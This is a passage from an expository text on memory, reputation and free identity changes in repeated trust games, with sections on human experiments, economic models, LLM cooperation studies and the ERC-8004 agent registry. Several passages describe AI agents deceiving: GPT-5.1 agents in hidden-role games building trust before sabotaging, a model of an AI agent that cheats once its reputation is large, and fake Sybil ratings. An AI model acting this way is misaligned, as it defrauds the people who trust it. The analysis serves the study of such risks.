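The algorithms above never forget a result, and many of them store very little. The learner from the opening example keeps two numbers for each name. Those numbers are useful only if the learner recognises a returning counterpart, recalls how he behaved, and still has the record at the next decision. People are often bad at recalling, while software does it well but needs someone to choose how long it keeps the record.

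### Keeping track of partners

Most of the evidence about people comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but they both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, a simple way to avoid exploitation is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player must remember one move per partner to do this.

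Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had people play this game repeatedly. Between rounds, half of them also turned over two of 32 cards, looking for matching pairs. People without the cards tended to repeat their last move after a good result and change it after a bad one, a strategy known as Pavlov. Those with the cards moved towards generous tit-for-tat, which still responds to the partner's moves but requires less memory and sometimes forgives a defection.

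The card game requires people both to store information and to keep replacing it. Soutschek and Schubert (2015), in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*, tested these demands separately. In one experiment, 19 volunteers played against a computer that copied their last move 80% of the time, while letters appeared on the screen between rounds. When they only had to spot one fixed letter, they cooperated more often after the computer had cooperated than after it had defected. When they had to compare each letter with the previous one, this difference disappeared, because they became more willing to cooperate after a defection. In another experiment, 15 volunteers had to remember either one digit or six for seven rounds, and the longer number made no significant difference. Soutschek and Schubert conclude that people have trouble updating what they remember about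 a partner rather than storing it, though an experiment with 15 people could easily miss an effect of storage.

If they are right, a distracted learner is easier to exploit. Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, found no effect of a second task on cooperation. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, found that people who had to classify tones while they played cooperated less and were less likely to punish.

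In all these experiments, a second task competed for people's attention. Even without a second task, people can forget what their partners did if they have many of them. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) showed 216 people the photographs and names of simulated partners, each of whom had either cooperated or not. When a partner reappeared, participants had to say what that partner had done last time, and they earned €0.05 for each correct answer. They were wrong 9.5% of the time with five partners, 22.5% with ten and 24.0% with fifteen. A pure guess is wrong half the time, so people with ten or fifteen partners seem to have been guessing in nearly half of the trials. Meeting just one other partner before the first one reappeared roughly doubled the error rate.

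Stevens and colleagues then simulated 99 players who forgot at the rates people had shown and used nine strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. The more successful strategies spread. Constant defection took over the whole population in 83% of the runs, and only 6.2% of the final moves were cooperative. With the lower error rates from the five-partner groups, the share rose only to 12.8%. The players couldn't choose their partners or refuse to deal with them, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which strategies they included.

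The experiment's task was also harder than the one most learners face. The computer chose each partner's move at random, so a general impression of the partner was no help. A real deceiver who usually cheats is easier to remember, because most dealings with him end the same way. The learner from the opening example needs only a rough tally, and its decisions are still fairly good if it misremembers some results. The table shows how honest a seller would seem to it in the long run if it remembered some good results as bad and some bad results as good. The learner deals with sellers who seem to be honest in more than 67% of their dealings.

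| How often the seller is honest | With 9.5% of results misremembered | With 24% of results misremembered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% | 71% |

The learner still recognizes a seller who always cheats, but it drops the seller who is honest 80% of the time, although dealing with him is profitable. It could avoid this mistake by allowing for its own memory errors. If it misremembers 24% of results, a seller who is just honest enough to be worth dealing with would seem honest 59% of the time, so the learner should deal with anyone who seems more honest than that.

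These calculations assume that a learner who forgets a result remembers the opposite. People may instead remember nothing and give their partner the benefit of the doubt. In the experiment in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, people in larger groups cooperated more, and their choices depended less on what their partner had done before. The researchers compared six explanations, and the best, by a narrow margin, was that people forget a partner's choice almost completely after about ten trials. If this is correct, forgetting helps deceivers in large groups, because people who have forgotten a defection go back to cooperating.

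### Whether people remember cheats better

Some evolutionary psychologists, notably Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, have argued that people are specially equipped to deal with cheats. If this includes remembering cheats better, a learner might forget a lot and still be safe.

Stevens and colleagues found no sign that people remember defections better than cooperation. Participants misremembered 19.2% of their partners' cooperative moves and 18.8% of their defections. But participants lost nothing when a partner defected, and they earned the same for correctly recalling either move, so they had no particular reason to remember defections.

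In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, people met their partners repeatedly and had to recall them after a long delay. They remembered the rarer type better, which meant cheats when most partners cooperated and cooperators when most partners cheated. This could explain why some experiments seemed to show a special memory for cheats, since people would remember cheats better in any group that had few of them.

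Mieth, Bell and Buchner found something similar with faces. People played against partners who looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy, then took a memory test that measured face recognition separately from memory for who had cheated. They were better at recalling cheating by partners who had looked trustworthy, but when they couldn't remember, they tended to guess that those partners had cooperated.

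Both results suggest that people remember what they didn't expect, which is an efficient use of limited memory. A buyer who deals with 95 honest sellers and five cheats needs to remember only the five, and can treat everyone else as honest. But if a cheat changes his name, the buyer will treat him as honest too.

### Records that run out

A learner can also lose information when a website deletes old ratings or shows only recent ones. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz analysed what happens when customers can see only part of a seller's past. Trust then rises and falls in cycles as the seller repeatedly rebuilds his reputation and exploits it.

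Suppose, for example, that customers see a seller's last five dealings. They order one unit if the latest dealing was a fraud, one more for each honest dealing since the most recent fraud, and six if they see no fraud. The seller earns 1 for each unit he delivers and 4 for each unit he is paid for but doesn't deliver.

| Honest dealings before each fraud | Seller's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
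| none | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 |
| 5, when the last fraud has just disappeared from view | 6.5 |
| he never cheats | 6.0 |

A deceptive seller does best by cheating as soon as his record looks clean. A customer who sees a past fraud on his record knows that he is a deceiver, but she can safely place a small order because he is still working to clear his record. If she ordered much more, he might cheat at once. A customer who sees a clean record may still be right to deal, even though deceivers cheat at that point. If half of all sellers never cheat and the rest follow this cycle, the deceivers have clean records one sixth of the time, so six in seven clean records belong to honest sellers.

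Longer records can end the cycle, because a seller who cheats loses too much business while he waits for the fraud to drop off his record. If customers saw a seller's last ten dealings and ordered up to eleven units, a seller who never cheated would earn 11 per round, while one who cheated whenever his record became clean would earn 9. Changing identity removes the wait if customers treat a newcomer like a seller with a clean record. The deceiver in the original example could then take a six-unit order under a new name every round and earn 24 each time.

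A learner with a short memory can still deter deception in some games. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who react only to their opponent's last few moves. Some strategies of this kind make full cooperation the opponent's best response, even if the opponent has a much longer memory. This works because the opponent has to keep meeting the same player, who can punish a defection soon afterwards.

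Old ratings can mislead when a service has changed, which is a good reason to let records fade. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that lets AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn uses a version of the beta calculation from the opening example, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. Scores run from 0 to 1. By Cairn's formula, an agent with ten fresh ratings of zero scores 0.18. After nine days without further ratings, it scores 0.44, close to the 0.5 given to an unrated agent.

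In one set of simulations, some agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The system caught 95% of them within the simulated period. Other agents then mostly avoided them, but once the bad ratings faded, the others tried them again and had to catch them again. The agents that gave wrong answers didn't have to plan this cycle or behave well to cause it.

A strict rule against using low-scoring agents made detection much worse. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if the system flags every liar and nobody else. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 based on enough recent ratings, because agents avoided the suspects and so produced no evidence against them.

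### When a longer history reduces cooperation

A language model can keep an exact transcript of every round in its instructions. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such a transcript affects cooperation. They had two or three copies of the same model play a game together for up to 500 rounds, and showed each copy between 0 and 80 of the previous rounds. They tested seven models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, and a public goods game in which players contribute to a shared pot.

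The models usually defected when they saw no history. In many settings, they cooperated most when they saw only the last few rounds, and less as the history grew. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
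| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated whenever they could see at least one past round.

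People show a similar pattern. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* reports that participants cooperated most when they could see two past rounds. In *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel found a case in an evolutionary model where societies with very little memory cooperated more than those with more.

Liu and colleagues found that the content of the history affected the models' cooperation, not only its length. In the trust game, they kept the transcript at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. This restored much of the cooperation. Reasoning often reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning.

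The partners were copies of the same model, and Liu and colleagues had not planted a deceiver among them, so the decline in cooperation left everyone worse off. Gemma's reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80. The same refusal to cooperate would have been sensible with a partner who had cheated for 80 rounds.

Some of the remedies would be dangerous with a deceptive partner. An invented history of cooperation leads an agent to trust someone who has actually defected, which is what a deceiver wants from a forged or erased record. Llama, which always cooperated when it didn't use reasoning, might also have kept cooperating with a partner who always defected. Liu and colleagues retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, and with 80 rounds of history it then cooperated almost all the time in all four games. Because 98% of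 those examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to trust partners more without learning to tell which ones to trust.

One experiment paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. The agent with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout. Liu and colleagues describe the short memory as a form of forgiveness that sustains cooperation. It also led the agent to keep cooperating with a partner that often did not cooperate in return.

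To measure how well memory protects models from cheats, researchers would have to give the models some partners who cooperate and some who cheat, and compare how they treat each kind. A useful memory would increase the difference in treatment, since a model that becomes equally suspicious of everyone hasn't learned whom to avoid.

### Reputation in a game with hidden roles

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, used a game that does contain deceivers, The Resistance: Avalon. Most players are good and a few are secretly evil. The players choose teams for a series of missions, which evil team members can sabotage. The good side wins by completing three missions, unless an evil player then correctly guesses which good player knew from the start who was evil. Ellawela ran 188 games between agents that all used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In most games, the agents had notes on one another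 from earlier games, which they wrote after learning everyone's role.

In one series, the same five agents played 50 games. After 20 games, Ellawela ranked them by how often the others had used words such as "trustworthy" about them. Over the remaining games, the top two joined 150 approved teams, 46% more than the 103 joined by the bottom two. The gap was 38% when teams that players had put themselves on were excluded.

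The agents clearly used their memories, but these players' reputations gave no information about who was evil in the current game. Roles were assigned at random each time, so in a five-player game every player had a 40% chance of being evil, whatever he had done before. One agent, Bob, warned another that relying on past games "can be a trap". The comparison also includes only two players in each group. The top players may have been lucky in their roles, both in the early games that earned them praise and in the later games when others chose them. The notes described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil.

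Memory could still help if the agents used it to learn how each player behaves when lying. To test this, Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without. The published comparison doesn't label the outcome, but its figures for games with memory match the evil side's win rates. If the comparison reports evil wins, the evil side won 40 games with memory and 48 without. That difference is consistent with memory helping, but it could be due to chance.

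The deceivers also improved when they could reason for longer. In five-player games with medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions succeed, apparently to build trust, in 9 of 12 games. With low effort, they did so in none of the six directly comparable games and in 27 of 76 games in the other series.

### Lists of bad names and lists of good names

A learner with limited storage can keep a list of names to avoid or a list of names to trust. If names were permanent, the shorter list would be the better choice, and people seem to choose this way when they remember the rarer type. Among 1,000 sellers, 20 of whom are cheats, the learner would need to list only the 20 cheats.

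When deceivers can change names freely, a list of bad names grows without limit and protects the learner very little. The deceiver in the opening example takes a new name after every two frauds, so over a million rounds the learner would list 500,000 names that he never uses again. A public history combining every buyer's experience would have the same weakness. But deleting old names is somewhat risky, because he could then reuse them. A buyer that remembers only its last ten purchases would forget a deceiver's name within ten rounds.

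A list of good names doesn't grow when deceivers merely invent new identities. A buyer who needs 20 reliable sellers can store 20 names and avoid unknown sellers by buying only from those 20. She still has to watch the list for deceivers who are building trust and for accounts that have changed hands.

A list of good names also shuts out honest newcomers, and it shrinks as sellers leave. If 5% of them left each year, only 12 of the 20 would remain after ten years. To replace those who leave, the buyer has to risk dealing with newcomers. If 10% of newcomers are honest and one dealing is enough to show which, she will be cheated nine times on average for each honest seller she finds. With the payoffs of the opening example, she will need 18 honest dealings to recover her losses. If a deceiver creates enough names to lower the share to 1%, she will be cheated 99 times on average and need 198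 honest dealings to recover, even though her list stays short.

Cairn combines the two kinds of list. It gives the score of any agent or tool on request, including those with bad ratings, but recommends only those with enough recent ratings. Under its formula, two ratings from the same day are enough at first, but not three days later. Newcomers therefore have trouble getting started, because agents that follow the recommendations won't use or rate them.

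Negative records are also harder to find. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn for tools and data sources by describing tasks that agents had used them for. The right tool or source appeared among the first five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly bad, and 72% of the time otherwise. Reports of failure resemble a description of the task less closely than reports of success do, so an agent that searches this way may miss the warnings others have left.

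## Free name changes and the distrust of newcomers

Distrusting unknown names protects a buyer from deceptive sellers who return under new ones, but it also harms honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick worked out the minimum harm when new names are free, and in their model it can be quite small.

### Punishing someone who can change names

In the model, players in a large population meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

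| | Other player cooperates | Other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player cheats | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. Friedman and Resnick measure welfare by the average payoff per round, which is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone cheats.

After each round, a share α of the players leave for reasons of their own, and the same number of new players arrive. With α at 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Everyone can see every past action taken under each name. Between rounds, a player can take a new name for free and pass as a newcomer. Players sometimes cheat when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse.

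If names were permanent, the community could punish the offender alone. Everyone would cheat a player who had broken the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. The offender would gain 1 unit immediately and lose 2 in the next round if he were still there. With α at 0.1, his expected loss would be 1.8, so cheating would leave him worse off. Mistakes would do little harm, because each one would lead to only one round of punishment.

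This rule fails when changing names is free, because the offender drops his name after every round and returns as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates. He earns 2 in every round, twice as much as an honest player.

The community could instead punish everybody by having all players cheat forever once anyone cheats. A cheater can't escape this by changing names, because nobody cooperates with anyone. He gains 1 unit once but loses 1 unit in each later round, and he can expect nine later rounds. If nobody ever made a mistake, this threat would sustain full cooperation.

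A single mistake would end cooperation, however. In a population of 1,000 where each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds on average, the chance of a round without mistakes is 37%, and the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Players could agree to forgive after a fixed period of punishment, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop. One malicious player could also end cooperation for the whole community, and Friedman and Resnick expect that somebody would do it for fun.

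### Paying your dues

Their alternative is to make a good record valuable, since a bad one is easy to drop. Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Veterans, whose names have a record of following the rule, cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers. A public random signal determines in each round whether they cheat, which happens with probability q. After one round, a newcomer who has followed the rule becomes a veteran. Someone who breaks the rule can expect everyone to cheat him under his old name, so he does better to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

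To work out how large q must be, suppose a veteran gains 1 unit by cheating when he should have cooperated. With probability 1 − α he is still there in the next round, when he returns as a newcomer. Ignoring mistakes, a share 1 − α of the players he might meet are veterans, and he loses 2 units if one cheats him, which happens with probability q. The remaining share α are newcomers. As a veteran he could have exploited one of them with probability q and gained 1 unit, but under his new name he cannot. The new name therefore lowers his expected payoff in that round by q(2(1 − α) + α), or q(2 − α).

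Cheating brings no advantage if (1 − α)q(2 − α) is at least 1, which requires q to be at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

The welfare loss depends on how often veterans cheat newcomers. A randomly chosen player is a veteran with probability 1 − α, meets a newcomer with probability α, and gets the signal to cheat with probability q. Multiplying these probabilities gives α/(2 − α). Each act of cheating lowers the players' combined payoff by 1, so average welfare is 1 − α/(2 − α).

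| Share replaced each round (α) | Average stay in rounds | Chance that veterans exploit newcomers (q) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

When α is 0.1, a newcomer expects to lose 0.05 units in her first round, instead of gaining 1 as she would in a fully cooperative community. After that she earns about 1.06 per round, because she sometimes exploits newcomers herself. Over an average stay she earns 9.47 units instead of 10. The shortfall is larger where people come and go quickly, because they have less time to make up for the first round.

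Friedman and Resnick give real examples of dues. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When people go online to trade cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation has to send his card first and hope the other trader reciprocates.

Unlike the pooled learner from the opening example, these communities at least deal with newcomers. Paying dues is unpleasant, but it ends.

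### Why no other rule does much better

A player can break any rule a community adopts and come back as a newcomer. Veterans will be deterred from doing this only if they expect to earn more over the rest of their stay than newcomers do. The difference must be at least 1/(1 − α), the gain from cheating divided by the chance of still being there in the next round. When α is 0.1, this is 1.11 units, exactly the amount lost to the dues.

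Imposing dues on newcomers only after a round in which someone had cheated would be fairer, since one of them might then be the cheater. But in a large population mistakes occur in nearly every round, so newcomers would face dues nearly every time. The community could also vary the dues with the number of violations, but one more violation among many would then barely change how newcomers are treated, so the dues would hardly deter anyone from cheating. Friedman and Resnick prove that only a small fraction of players can each, by cheating, greatly change how the next round's newcomers are treated.

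The community must therefore make newcomers worse off in ordinary rounds, and the least wasteful way to do this is for veterans to exploit them as a form of dues. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 units and the veteran gains 1, so the gap between them widens by 3 while their combined payoff falls by 1. If newcomers instead began with small stakes and worked their way up, as a cautious buyer might prefer, nobody would receive the value they missed. Friedman and Resnick conclude that such slow starts are less efficient than dues.

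The theorem covers populations large enough that few rounds pass without a mistake. In a group of 50 whose members each slip once in 1,000 rounds, 95% of rounds are free of mistakes. Penalizing newcomers only after a round with a mistake would deter cheating just as well, because a cheat would know that his own violation would trigger the penalty. Small groups can therefore usually accept newcomers without penalizing them, provided that no member is malicious.

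### Whether cooperation survives when strategies compete

Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, drop the assumption that players agree on a rule and instead let strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few players using a different one can't do better and take over.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With permanent names and enough repetition, tit-for-tat is stable. Free name changes make it unstable. Tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers, so a player who always cheats and changes his name after every round gets 5 per round, while tit-for-tat players get 3 with one another.

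Tit-for-tat players still do worse than the cheat if they become more cautious, unless they never cooperate with strangers. If they cooperate with strangers half the time, the cheat averages 3 per round, while tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 with one another because pairs that start badly keep punishing each other.

Charging for new names does solve the problem. Feldman and Chuang show that the cheat can't take over if a new name costs more than the extra gain from cheating divided by the chance of another round. With an extra gain of 2 and a 90% chance of another round, that minimum is 2/0.9, or 2.22. Friedman and Resnick's model gives the same minimum, whether the penalty for a new name is a fee or bad treatment. If a name costs between 2.22 and 4, a cheat still does best by changing it every round, but he earns less than the cooperators do. Above 4, he does better to keep his name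 and accept the punishment.

Another model gives players shared records. In each round, one player of a pair can help the other by giving up some of her own payoff. Helping gives her a good score and refusing gives her a bad one. Some players help anyone with a good score, and help strangers with probability p. If half of these players start with good scores, they can defeat cheats who change names only if p is below one half, and even that may not be enough. Once the cheats have gone, welfare is proportional to p, so a population that helps strangers 40% of the time gets 40% of the welfare it would get by always helping them.

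Much of this loss seems to come from how the scores work. A player who refuses to help a suspicious stranger gets a bad score, and others then refuse to help her. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, veterans keep their good standing when they exploit a newcomer, because everyone knows that the rule allows it.

### Learning the rule from results

The players in Friedman and Resnick's equilibrium don't have to learn anything, because they know the rule and the complete history, and they know that the others will comply. A learner with only outcome feedback would have trouble reaching this equilibrium or staying in it.

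With α at 0.1, a veteran who follows the rule perfectly still cheats in about 6% of rounds. A learner that only counts good and bad results can't distinguish this cheating from real violations. To do that, it also has to know which names were new at the time and whether the signal was for veterans to collect.

The learner would also draw the wrong conclusion about newcomers. In the equilibrium, the dues deter deliberate name changes, so newcomers are as honest as everyone else and the learner has no bad experience with them to learn from. A learner that kept a pooled belief about newcomers would therefore start to trust them. Identity resets would then become profitable again, deceivers would return, and the learner would have to suffer new losses before it became wary.

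In a prisoner's dilemma, veterans have a selfish reason to keep exploiting newcomers, because it gives them a higher payoff than cooperating. The learner in the opening example has no such reason to refuse an honest newcomer, because it earns nothing by doing so.

Players might also settle into a worse equilibrium in which everyone always cheats, because no single player gains by cooperating when everyone else cheats. Wibral's laboratory market, in which some sellers could erase their ratings, provides evidence of what people do when nobody gives them a rule.

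Friedman and Resnick make two other assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that the public history is accurate, and they set aside whether players' own reports are reliable. The second is that players are paired at random. If people could choose their partners, someone with two new names could have them deal with each other, and both would become veterans without first accepting the poor treatment newcomers get.

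### Charging for a name

A community that charges an entry fee for each name can treat newcomers well. For players who value money and game payoffs equally, the fee has to be at least 1.11 units when α is 0.1. If the organisers share the fees among the players, no money is lost and a typical honest player gets back what she paid. But people who expect to leave early would still lose by joining, and others might stay just to collect the payments.

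If the organisers keep the fees, differences in how people value money can make it impossible to set one fee that admits the poor and deters the rich. Friedman and Resnick describe a population in which a unit of money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee has to be about 111 units to deter a rich player, but a poor player would earn only 10 units over an average stay, so she wouldn't join. The poor could just afford a fee of 10 units, but a rich cheat would feel it as a loss of 0.1 and gain 1 each time he cheated.

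Alternatives to a plain fee have their own drawbacks. A tedious registration process takes up cheats' time, but it wastes everyone else's too. A deposit that players forfeit if they cheat costs honest players much less, but someone must have the authority to decide who has cheated. People on the Internet often distrust such authorities, which is why Friedman and Resnick see an advantage in plain fees.

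### One name for life

Their preferred solution is a special name that each person can get only once. Other names remain available, but everyone cheats players who use them, so only a player who plans to misbehave would want one. The community can then punish offenders and welcome everyone else, as it could with permanent names. The only losses come from mistakes, and nobody is too poor to join.

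An intermediary has to issue these names, and players may not want it to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick solve this with a blind signature, which lets someone sign a document without reading it. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The player writes her new name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name.
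2. The intermediary checks that she has not asked for a name before, then signs the outside of the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
3. The player opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to other players, who can see that the intermediary approved the name.

The intermediary knows that she has a name but not which one. In practice, encryption replaces the envelope. The intermediary could still guess her name if it appeared in the game just after her request, so she should wait a random time before using it.

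The method depends on reliable proof of people's real-life identities, and a deceiver who can borrow other people's identities can still get several names. Douceur showed that preventing Sybil identities requires a central authority, which here is the intermediary. The community also has to decide how widely each name applies. A single name for all online auctions would give a buyer more history to judge by, but a seller of sex toys may not want to use the same name to sell children's toys.

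A permanent name also prevents an honest player from starting over. If name changes were free, a good seller whom the learner dropped after some bad luck could try again under a new name. If he had to keep his name, the learner would never deal with him again.

### When a good reputation is worth exploiting

The dues in Friedman and Resnick's model are high enough to deter cheating only because cheating always gains 1 unit. Even if veterans exploited newcomers every time, one round of dues would deter only gains of up to 1.71 units when α is 0.1. A player with a good reputation may be able to gain far more by cheating.

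In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) make the possible gain from cheating depend on reputation. An AI agent sells a service and attracts more business when it has better ratings and a longer record. In each round, it can work honestly and earn a fee, or take some of the money that customers have entrusted to it and start again with almost no reputation. An agent with a good reputation has more to lose by cheating, but it can also take more because customers have entrusted it with more money.

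In the simplest version, the agent considers only the current round. Let v be its volume of business, where 1 is the maximum. The agent can take a share θ of this or earn a fee f per unit. It may have to put up a deposit d per unit, which it forfeits if it cheats. Locking up the deposit costs it a for each unit deposited. Starting again costs K. Cheating then pays more than honest work if

(θ − f − d(1 − a))v > K.

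In the main numerical example, θ is 0.7, f is 0.06 and K is 0.05. Without a deposit, cheating earns more than honest work in the current round once business exceeds 8% of the maximum. Honest work also takes effort, which this condition leaves out, so cheating is slightly more attractive still.

An agent that looks ahead cheats if (θ − f − d(1 − a))v − K is larger than the future earnings it gives up. Those earnings are the value of carrying on honestly, minus the cost of good service and the value of starting again. The two values depend on β, the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one.

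If reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than f/(1 − β), which is what the agent would earn in fees on each unit of business if it stayed honest forever. With a fee of 0.06, this threshold is 0.6 if β is 0.9 and 1.2 if β is 0.95. An agent that can take 0.7 therefore becomes more tempted as its reputation improves if β is 0.9, but less tempted if β is 0.95.

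A more tempted agent doesn't always cheat, since its choice also depends on what it loses by starting again. With β = 0.9 and no deposit, Gatta and colleagues' formula for slowly changing reputations gives the following results.

| Cost of starting again (K) | The agent cheats if its business exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing (it always cheats) |
| 0.01 | 5% of the maximum |
| 0.05 | 45% of the maximum |
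| 0.10 | 95% of the maximum |

An agent that faces a cost of 0.05 is therefore honest while small and cheats once it is large, like a deceiver who waits for the stakes to rise. If it also had to deposit 10% of its business, at a cost of 3% of the deposit per round, it would stay honest at any size. Removing the gain from cheating within a single round would take a much larger deposit, about 60%.

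Deposits have disadvantages too. They make honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent responds by putting less effort into its service. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can make a very reputable agent more tempted to cheat. Under the model's assumptions, however, this never makes an otherwise honest agent cheat.

An agent that cheats may not need a new name. If its old name keeps part of its reputation after the fraud, the agent loses less by cheating than if it had to start again under a new one. In the numerical solutions, cheating was generally worthwhile at fewer levels of reputation when the agent had to start again. Free name changes are most dangerous when customers trust new names, and customers who ignore recent fraud under an old name create much the same problem.

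The customers in this model don't think ahead. They send more business to an agent with a better record, even when the agent is so large that it is certain to cheat. They resemble the coarse receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment in this respect. Customers who understood the agent's incentives could keep it honest in the example above by holding its business below 45% of the maximum, but this would be hard to arrange because each customer controls only her own order. The simple formulas also become unreliable when reputations change quickly, and the model hasn't yet been tested on data from real agents.

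### A public registry of AI agents

Gatta and colleagues apply their model to ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. The standard describes three registries, one that gives each agent an identity, one that holds ratings from its clients, and one that is meant to hold independent checks of its work. Anyone can register an agent without saying who controls it, so the registry shows that a name is the same as before but not who is behind it. The identity is also a token that its owner can sell, and any good record attached to it passes to the buyer.

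*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the records from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between the launch in January 2026 and 13 May. It found 173,473 registered agents, most of which were not working services.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
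| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Other studies support this. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum analysis of 34,019 registrations, found that 95% had no recorded client. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) also found many registrations and little activity.

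More recent totals are much higher, but they differ. In October 2026, the monitoring site ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of them with a readable description. A running count in Lehmann (2026), *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*, is 1,172,447. The counts may cover different blockchains, so comparing them doesn't reliably show growth. They are also a poor measure of how many people are involved, because some platforms register thousands of agents and then pass them on to users.

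The ratings give a buyer little protection. An owner can't rate his own agent from the account that controls it, but he can open another account and use that. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. These costs would deter only frauds worth a few cents, by the rule that a new name must cost at least as much as its owner can gain by cheating. If buyers ignored the ratings, cheats would gain nothing by faking them, but honest agents would have no reputation to protect.

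One hostile reviewer can sharply lower an agent's average rating, because the registry offers a simple average of the ratings a user selects and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has 100 ratings that average 90, a single rating of −7,990 brings the average down to 10. Reviewers also use different scales, with some recording an agent's revenue in dollars and others giving a score out of five. The standard includes a warning that users should choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues note that no system for judging the reviewers exists yet.

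A deceiver may not even need to abandon a name, because each blockchain keeps its own ratings. In *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a developer describes running one agent on three blockchains, with three identities and three separate scores, and nothing in the records proves that the identities belong to the same agent. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores that agents registered on more than one blockchain received on each.

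The registry for independent checks is meant for higher-stakes work. Validators could, for example, repeat an agent's work and put up money that they lose if they report falsely. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains by May, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the registry out because it held too little data. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* currently lets agents list themselves without supporting any method of establishing trust. A listing then only helps others find the agent.

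## A laboratory market in which sellers could erase their ratings

Each buyer in Wibral's experiment had to decide, without an agreed rule, how far to trust an unknown seller. In one version of the market, that seller might have just erased a bad record.

### Three markets

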